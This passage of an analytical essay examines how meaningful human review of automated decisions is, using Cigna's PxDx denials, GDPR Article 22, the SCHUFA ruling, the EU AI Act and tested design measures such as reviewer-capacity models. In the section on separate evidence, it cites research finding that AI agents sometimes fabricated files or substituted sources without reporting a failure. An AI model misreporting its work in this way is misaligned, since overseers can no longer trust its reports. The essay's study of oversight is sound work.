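But his argument depends on the operator having no more information than the system, which is not always true. The British board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped the Patriot crew. Petrov had the reports of other observers and years of experience with the software. Santoro also expects rules set in advance to do better than a person in novel situations, but Petrov did better when sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm. One success is weak evidence that people usually would, particularly since Petrov himself put the odds at 50–50.

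Watching for a general drift also works better when each mistake does little harm. The F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado. An operator who watched only for patterns would have had one earlier shootdown to learn from, and might not have heard about it in time. When a single error can kill, there is a case for also having a person check each attack, provided that person has separate information and enough time to use it.

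Santoro would extend responsibility to designers, buyers and senior leaders, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. For Lavender, his approach would focus on whoever accepted the reported error rate of one in ten. That seems fairer than placing all the responsibility on an officer who has 20 seconds to decide. It would also need records of who chose each setting and why, which armies rarely publish.

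### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave a group of experts two years to draft a text. According to *The Science Diplomat* (November 2026), they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

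The drafters will have to decide what counts as human control. If the rules cover only weapons that select and attack targets without a person, they may leave out systems that recommend targets for someone to approve, as Lavender did by the officers' account. Under such rules, an army could obey a ban on fully autonomous attacks and still give its officers 20 seconds to review each name.

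## Insurance denials, credit scores and the legal meaning of human involvement

One of the Israeli officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine* said he had about 20 seconds for each name. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly took much less time to refuse a request for payment. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all.

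The denials came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it would pay for each. Software compared claims with the list and sent the mismatches to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Many American states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

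Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because of it, since the reviews came after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx was "not powered by AI or an algorithm". In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate but didn't offer another. According to Cigna, the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial.

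Cigna's list of what the directors looked at does not include the patient's medical records, so the two sides may agree that no one opened them. They disagree about how long the directors took and whether looking at codes counts as a review.

### What the signature added

A doctor who sees only the codes repeats a comparison the software already made. She might notice that the software applied the wrong line of the list, but not that a patient's symptoms justified an unusual test. Her *d* is zero for errors that are visible only in the file, however much authority she has to refuse.

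Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside the company read his medical record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. The outside doctor had information that the doctor who signed the first denial apparently never saw, and had no stake in the decision.

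Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people with wrongly denied claims appeal at that rate, appeals can correct at most one wrongful denial in 20, even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

Cigna's best defence is that doctors exercised their judgment earlier, when they wrote the coverage policies. Michael Santoro made a similar argument about the white van, that a hurried person at the end adds little if the criteria are good. Reading all 300,000 files at five minutes each would also take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. But if doctors exercised their judgment only in advance, a denial letter with a doctor's signature misleads the patient about who considered the case. It is also unclear how good the PxDx list was, because nobody has published the share of its denials that a doctor would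 have reversed after reading the file.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about how Cigna's doctors actually worked.

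Cigna promised in its insurance plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. It argued that it had kept this promise because directors approved the denials. Drozd replied that this interpretation would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He reached this conclusion even under the legal standard most favourable to Cigna.

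California law also says that only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that, by the patients' account, the algorithm was making the denials. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't even oversee it.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He also held that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that their denials had not gone through PxDx and those plaintiffs had produced no evidence in reply.

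The case is still far from a verdict. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

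### Article 22 and token reviewers

Drozd was interpreting an insurance plan and a state law about doctors. European law has a more general rule about automated decisions, and its drafters foresaw that human review could be nominal. When the European Commission explained a draft data protection law in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective and indisputable, so a human decision-maker may rely on it too heavily and stop taking responsibility for the decision.

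Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

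The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to put a person in the process. Once a person takes part in the decision, the article no longer applies, and the applicant loses the right to demand human intervention. If a token reviewer were enough to avoid the article, the applicant would be worse off than with no reviewer, because they would have neither a real check nor the right to ask for one.

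In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, review by a doctor who saw only a procedure code and a diagnosis code would probably not count as human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

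It is less clear what a person who does intervene is supposed to achieve. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that EU law assumes a person can repair a failed automated decision, but does not explain whether that person's presence makes somebody accountable or is largely symbolic.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Sometimes one company runs the computer and another employs the person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

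In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The loan applicant, OQ, could then have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it.

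The court therefore focused on the step that determined the result rather than on the loan officer. An officer who refuses everyone with a poor score is only carrying out that result, even if the bank's procedures call the refusal her decision.

But "draws strongly" is difficult to measure, because a careful officer and one who never reads the applications can have the same refusal and approval rates. A court would need to know what the officers read and what they decided when an application contained good evidence against the score.

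The ruling also places the duty to provide human intervention on SCHUFA, which may not be able to offer much of a review. Its employees can correct a debt recorded against the wrong person, but they probably can't judge whether an applicant's new job makes a loan affordable, because the bank has that information. A useful review might need someone at both SCHUFA and the bank. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised such scores.

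### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under Britain's data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

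The same Act makes it easier for organisations to automate decisions. They may now take most significant decisions entirely by computer if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, so they would cover an insurer that automatically rejected claims on the basis of diagnosis codes.

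The word "meaningful" rules out the most perfunctory sign-offs, but the Act sets no minimum for the reviewer's time or information. Ministers can make regulations that say which kinds of involvement do or don't count. They could exclude batch signing, but they could also classify a weak check as meaningful, which would remove the applicant's safeguards.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR and the British test mainly determine which rights a person has after a decision. The EU's AI Act requires companies to prepare for oversight beforehand. It divides the work between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The oversight rules cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

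Article 14 is mostly about the provider. Its first paragraph, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

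The fourth paragraph sets out what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

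Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff.

Together, the two articles cover about half of what Owen had.

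| What a check needs | What Articles 14 and 26 provide |
|---|---|
| Information from outside the system | No requirement, only help with interpreting the system's own output |
| Enough time | No mention, unless it counts as "necessary support" |
| Competence | The deployer must choose competent, trained people |
| Authority to stop the action | The provider must make it technically possible, and the deployer must grant it |
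| Freedom from penalty for stopping | No mention |
| A place before the point of no return | No general requirement |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A lender could let its software refuse applicants immediately while an employee monitored the results, and still comply if the employee could intervene effectively. The applicant would then have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

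Schwemer and Koivisto object that the Act requires almost superhuman abilities of the overseer, who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. A defender could reply that the words "appropriate and proportionate" let a provider require less where the risk is lower, but those words also give the provider room to do very little.

### Two people for a biometric match

The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to identify someone in a video. *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These separate checks are similar to those at the American nuclear plants where a verifier reads the label afresh.

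The rule might be a weaker check than it appears. Facial recognition searches for the most similar face, so when it is wrong it tends to produce a lookalike. Two employees who each compare the same two photographs could easily make the same mistake, as the three people at Citibank did. A second check based on other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day, would be much more independent. The Act's preamble also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, so the same person can both run the system and oversee it.

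The requirement for two people also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm, because it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception is easier to justify in an emergency, such as when a suspect is walking through a station and a second check could take too long, than in an unhurried search of old footage.

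### When the rules apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties would have begun.

For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that systems already in use also get a grace period. A private company's older system generally falls under the rules only once its design changes significantly.

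The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so Article 22 continued to apply unchanged.

A process like PxDx might fall outside the AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which seems to fit Cigna's description of a simple list. The Act's high-risk uses include pricing health insurance but don't expressly include a private insurer's decisions about individual claims. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing, however simple, so it would be more useful to a European patient in van Terheyden's position.

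### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier criticize Article 14 for making the provider responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the working environment and whether staff have to answer for the result. Research suggests that these also affect the bias. A bank could buy well-designed software and give each employee 400 applications a day, and the only explicit duty concerning the bias would still fall on the provider.

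Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will think they can meet the duty just by giving notice. A line in the manual saying that people tend to trust computers too much would probably do little, since Skitka's participants followed wrong instructions just as often when the screen told them to verify. They read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. The article's first paragraph supports this reading, because it calls for systems that people can *effectively* oversee. They suggest that the technical standards now being drafted should refer to current research, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

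Enforcement would still be difficult. One bad decision can't prove that an overseer was biased, because anybody can make a mistake. A regulator would need a series of decisions and would have to know which were wrong. For loans, part of that information never exists, because a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid.

A strong duty could also lead a provider worried about its liability to add so many warnings that overseers started rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. That might suit a regulator, but an applicant with an excellent score could lose a loan because a sceptical loan officer ignored it.

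### Evidence before adoption

Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. According to the summary of his argument in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), oversight rules make controversial government algorithms seem legitimate without fixing their flaws, and shield vendors and agencies from accountability. An agency that would struggle to defend using an algorithm alone can say that an official makes the final decision.

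Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that experiments support the form of oversight it plans to use. The public would then have a chance to review and approve this justification before the agency adopted the system. Under this proposal, Poland's employment services would have needed evidence that client advisors with excessive workloads could spot a wrong category.

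The AI Act does a little to ensure that human oversight is a real check. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess which oversight measures the system needs and document them. But for most stand-alone systems the provider checks its own compliance, and nothing requires it to measure how many errors an overseer catches.

Green's proposal has drawbacks. If an algorithm is better than the officials it would assist, waiting for evidence prolongs the officials' mistakes, and they got their jobs without having to pass a similar test. An agency might also satisfy the requirement by studying fresh, attentive volunteers, whose rate of catching errors would be a poor predictor of the rate among staff in a busy office. These are reasons to keep the test proportionate and to repeat it after adoption, but they don't seem to justify relying on an untested overseer, particularly for decisions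 that are hard to reverse. Green was writing about governments, and a private insurer has no obvious public body to approve its plans, though its regulator could ask for the same evidence.

### Three kinds of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law takes too little account of how a person and a system are connected. They borrow from computer science the idea of an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question is a *real query* if different answers can lead the program to different outputs. The person can also halt the program, but halting doesn't count as an output.

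| Setup | Number of real queries | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver takes the suggested route or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer becomes the output | The driver chooses between the fastest route, the most economical and others |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The planner asks when and why she is travelling, and may suggest the train instead |

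In mathematical terms, an endpoint action is a *many-one reduction* of the problem to the person, which allows one query, and an involved interaction is a *Turing reduction*, which allows many. A person who is queried only once has to settle everything that remains in a single answer, and so needs to be more capable. With many queries, the same person can help to solve a wider range of problems and has more chances to notice something wrong. Chiodo and colleagues therefore favour involved interaction, though they acknowledge that each extra query creates more paths the process could take and makes the result harder to predict or explain. In their view, designers face an unavoidable trade-off between explaining such a system and assigning legal responsibility for it.

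The classification is useful for a case like Cigna's because it depends on what happens if the doctor refuses to sign. She is only monitoring if the claim stays in a queue, but if Cigna then pays the claim, her answer determines the output and she performs an endpoint action. A court could establish this from the software without guessing at her state of mind.

But her decision would count as an endpoint action even if she made it in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. Owen, who could only let the deletion command run or stop it, would count as a trivial monitor, even though he saved the invoices. The classification describes what a person's answer can change, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. It doesn't cover whether the person knows enough to give a good answer. Chiodo and colleagues note that a gatekeeper who can only say no may still be crucial to safety, so "trivial" is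 best read as a mathematical term.

### The case for requiring a person

One of the best arguments for these laws is that people need to be able to contest a decision and have someone hear them. This holds even if human reviewers catch no more errors than a machine would. A person can read a letter about bone pain and see why it matters, even if whoever wrote the list of codes didn't foresee that explanation. But the applicant has to know what to contest. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a bare formula isn't enough. The case concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

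The need to let people contest decisions is enough to justify a human reviewer at the appeal stage, which is cheaper than having one for every decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms may remove posts automatically, but qualified staff must take part in handling complaints. But most people don't complain, as Cigna's 5 per cent estimate suggests, and those who do may have more time, money or confidence than the rest.

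Dignity is another argument for human involvement. Many people feel that a refusal of medical payment or a loan should come from somebody who has considered their circumstances, even if a computer would have reached the same answer. Schwemer and Koivisto are wary of assuming that people deserve this trust, because human decisions can be flawed in familiar ways and good automation might improve on them. Their warning is fair about accuracy but has less force against someone who wants a person to consider their case, though a batch signature doesn't give them that either.

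The accountability argument is that a named person must be able to give reasons for a decision and answer for them. If nobody at a company has considered a claim, the company can only repeat the rule to a patient who asks why it was denied. But putting a junior employee's name on the letter can also make that employee what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Responsibility therefore has to extend to whoever designed the process and set the pace of review.

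Requiring real review also changes how much an automated system is worth to the company that uses it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, after paying for every such test without review. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price Cigna would have lost money on the denials and would probably have kept paying for the tests. A rule that a doctor must open the file could therefore protect these patients even if the doctor never disagreed with the software. Insurers would also pay for some tests that patients didn't need. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse those tests.

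## Design measures that have been proposed and tested

An insurer that wanted its doctors to read every patient's file would have to give each doctor far fewer claims. Most ways of improving a human check similarly add expense, delay or inconvenience. Researchers have tested some of these measures in experiments, while the case for others rests mainly on what went wrong without them.

### Sending people fewer requests

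The simplest way to give reviewers more time for each decision is to send them fewer decisions. A company can specify what an agent may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no judgment, and group related steps so that a person reviews them together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three. However, some harmful actions will then never reach a person.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models this trade-off. A program gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer who starts out perfect and gets tired. If the reviewer has capacity for C requests and has already handled ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

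max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With capacity for 25 reviews, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further request, reaching 60 per cent after 45 requests and 20 per cent after 65, where it stays.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or an outright block. If the program sends all 125 to the reviewer, about 47 of the dangerous actions (57 per cent) get through. If it sends only 80 of the 125 (64 per cent), about 35 (42 per cent) get through. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but the reviewer has 45 fewer requests to handle, and would have had only a one-in-five chance of catching each dangerous action among the last 45 in the longer queue.

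| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything | Lowest share that gets through | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

This is a simulation, and its result comes largely from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed instead of measuring in real people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, so a rested reviewer may be much less effective than in the simulation. The labels are debatable too. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one labelled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45.

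In Yan's experiment, people who received ten requests stopped no larger a share of the bad actions than people who received 18. This is weak evidence against Turan's model, because 18 decisions are probably too few to tire anyone. The filter is a bigger problem, because Turan's scoring program could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the reviewer nearly every safe one. A company with such a poor filter can't safely reduce its reviewers' work by much.

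### Judging before seeing the advice

Another measure is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. This protects them from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, and it leaves a record of each time they change their minds.

Mitchell and colleagues rely here on *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Some had to answer before they saw an AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose software by user satisfaction would probably pick a design that does less to prevent overreliance. The designs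 were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to others.

Answering before seeing a language model's answer doesn't guarantee that people will stick with a correct one. The physicians in Chanda's dermatology study answered first, and when the model was wrong they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

The EDPS suggests asking people, where time allows, to make their own decision before they see the software's, partly because this makes automation bias easier to detect. But the person then has to do the whole task, so the software may save no time. The measure is also harder to apply to agents. Ruth could hardly have written the deletion command herself, but she could have listed the folders she expected to lose and compared her list with the agent's.

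### Evidence from another source

Owen caught the bad deletion because his list of backups came from the storage system, not the agent. Separate evidence raises *d*, the share of harmful actions a person notices, specifically when the agent's account is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies have another program compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its commands. They also suggest testing the agent by deleting a file, asking the agent to summarise it, and checking whether the agent reports that the file is missing. Research they cite found that agents sometimes fabricated files or substituted other sources instead of reporting a failure.

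Having a system explain its recommendation does not reliably help a person catch its errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. The EDPS also cites research in which explanations seemed to reduce overreliance, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether the person has a reason to check it.

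Those experiments tested explanations, not separate evidence. The Citibank payment is more instructive about separate evidence, because the checker found his own mistake as soon as he looked at the amounts instead of the settings.

Somebody has to build and maintain the second source, and it may be less independent than it looks. The Patriot crew learned nothing from the Tornado's missing reply that the computer hadn't already taken into account. A second reviewer can also lack independence. The EDPS recommends that in some settings two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer. This stops one from copying the other, but both can still misunderstand the same form.

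### Delays and staged execution

Delaying an irreversible action gives other checks a chance to catch mistakes. If Citibank had held the Revlon payment until ten the next morning, the checker's routine comparison would have caught the error before the money left.

A delay helps only if something useful happens during it. The one-second pause in Uber's software did not help a driver who didn't know it had begun. An extra 20 minutes with the same misleading note would not have helped Ruth either.

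Staged execution means carrying out a small part of an action first and looking at the result. Citigroup's London trading software had a similar effect because it spread the share sale over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel part of it. Citibank could have paid one lender and checked the amount before paying the others.

A company can go further with files and make the action reversible. If the storage system had moved the invoices to a holding area for 30 days, Ruth's mistake would have taken a few minutes to fix. Where possible, this is probably better than any improvement to the reviewer, because it works even if nobody was paying attention. It uses storage space, and it doesn't suit data that the company must legally erase. Delays also do more harm in some settings than in others. A late interest payment may bring a penalty, and a missile crew under attack can't wait at all.

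### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience testing human checks with planted errors. At many of them, a computer occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button if they suspect a threat, and immediately learns whether the item was fake. The system also records misses. This method, called threat image projection, also means officers see threats more often, which should help because people get worse at searching when they almost never find anything.

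Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The computer added them to 2.9 per cent of bags. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their luggage. Officers caught the items in 79 per cent of the tests. Officers who did better on the planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests.

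But officers scored higher on the fake bombs than in the covert tests, so an airport shouldn't expect an officer who catches 90 per cent of fake bombs to catch 90 per cent of real ones. One reason may be that some of the images are recognisably fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) describe a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and others that lay at an odd angle to the items around them. They showed 600 images to 83 officers. The bombs inside shoe heels were no easier to find, but officers did find the misaligned items more easily. About one image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimate that without those images, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of planted threats instead of 11.7 per cent, so the effect is small.

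Average scores at Buser's airport also rose over the four years. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

A good score on planted images is also weak evidence of how well the rest of the checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover agents had got potential weapons past American airport security in 67 of 70 tests. In one, a search by hand missed a fake explosive taped to an agent's back, which no X-ray score would have predicted. ABC News reported that results two years later were better but still poor. *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, found weaknesses in both the equipment and the officers' performance. The tests can also be faulty. GAO, the audit office of the US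 Congress, notes that the airport security agency identified deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015.

### The right to stop the line

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord or press a button to call a team leader for help. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. John Shook worked for Toyota when it opened a joint plant with General Motors in California in the 1980s. He writes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that when a General Motors colleague asked whether Toyota really intended to give these workers the right to stop the line, the answer was that workers would have an obligation to stop it.

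The arrangement mainly raises *s*, the share of noticed problems that a person stops. The worker doesn't have to be certain, because pulling the cord brings a second opinion before the line stops. A needless pull usually takes a minute or two of the team leader's time. The arrangement doesn't help with defects the worker can't see, and Toyota's reputation for quality is only weak evidence that it works, since the company did many other things differently.

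Copying the cord without the attitude behind it probably achieves little. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. An employee who believes the company wants a payment sent may likewise not use a formal right to stop it.

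Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing overseers who gain nothing from an approval. Work slows down without the targets, and overseers with nothing to gain often know less about the job.

### Limits that need no attention

Some controls work even if nobody notices a problem. One was the cap on the total value of an order at Citigroup's New York desk. OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a research job's model if the permission system fails. An agent without permission to delete archives can't delete them, even if its user is too tired to check what it does.

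The EDPS also points out that software won't hand over a case it can't handle unless it detects the difficulty, though designers often assume it will. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it depends on something simple, such as an amount of money.

Limits reduce *H*, the number of harmful actions that reach a person. Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.4 sees ten harmful actions, so six get through on average. If an automatic limit blocks eight of the ten, the reviewer sees only two, and an average of 1.2 get through. More would get through if the actions the limit misses are also hard for people to spot. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5 per cent of the commands that its classifier had missed, and at that rate about 1.9 would get through. In both cases the limit stops eight harmful actions, while the reviewer stops fewer than one on average.

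Choosing the right limit is difficult. A limit low enough to stop most mistakes also blocks legitimate work, so people ask for exceptions that somebody has to review, while a higher limit lets smaller mistakes through. Limits work best for harms that a program can measure, such as overspending, and are much harder to write for harms such as misleading a customer.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

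Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's warning about unused skills to anyone who supervises AI agents, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who let an agent do the work practise less, understand less of what it does and become worse at judging it, while beginners may never acquire the skill.

Some of the evidence cited for this claim is fairly direct. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. Other evidence is less direct, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, or developers' own accounts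 of losing touch with their code. None of it measures how the share of errors caught by people who approve agents' actions changes over months or years, which would be the best test of the claim.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on people's approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which in turn make users less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and haven't measured it.

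One of three objections Mitchell and colleagues respond to is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is convincing, but the second is harder to judge because more capable agents might also make fewer mistakes.

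They partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they point out that someone alert still has to read a clearer log and that no interface can fix an employer's staffing. The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences can't achieve it if users prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

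Their remedies fall into six groups:

- friction at important moments, such as answering first;
- careful choice of which decisions need a person;
- monitoring of how well people review;
- training, including regular practice without AI;
- breaks, shifts and rotation;
- roles that reward good oversight.

This list of measures was assembled from earlier research and not tested as a package. One study cited for rotation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), supports it well. Participants monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes midway caught significantly more of the automation's later failures than those who never did. Ten minutes of manual work costs an employer little, but maintaining skills that take years to learn is expensive.

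### Time and working conditions

In 2025 the EDPS recommended that organisations using automated decision-making give reviewers enough time. It noted that the time needed depends on the question, since confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. It also recommended stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, citing the example of social media moderators, who often work for subcontractors, have seconds to judge disturbing material and may get no counselling.

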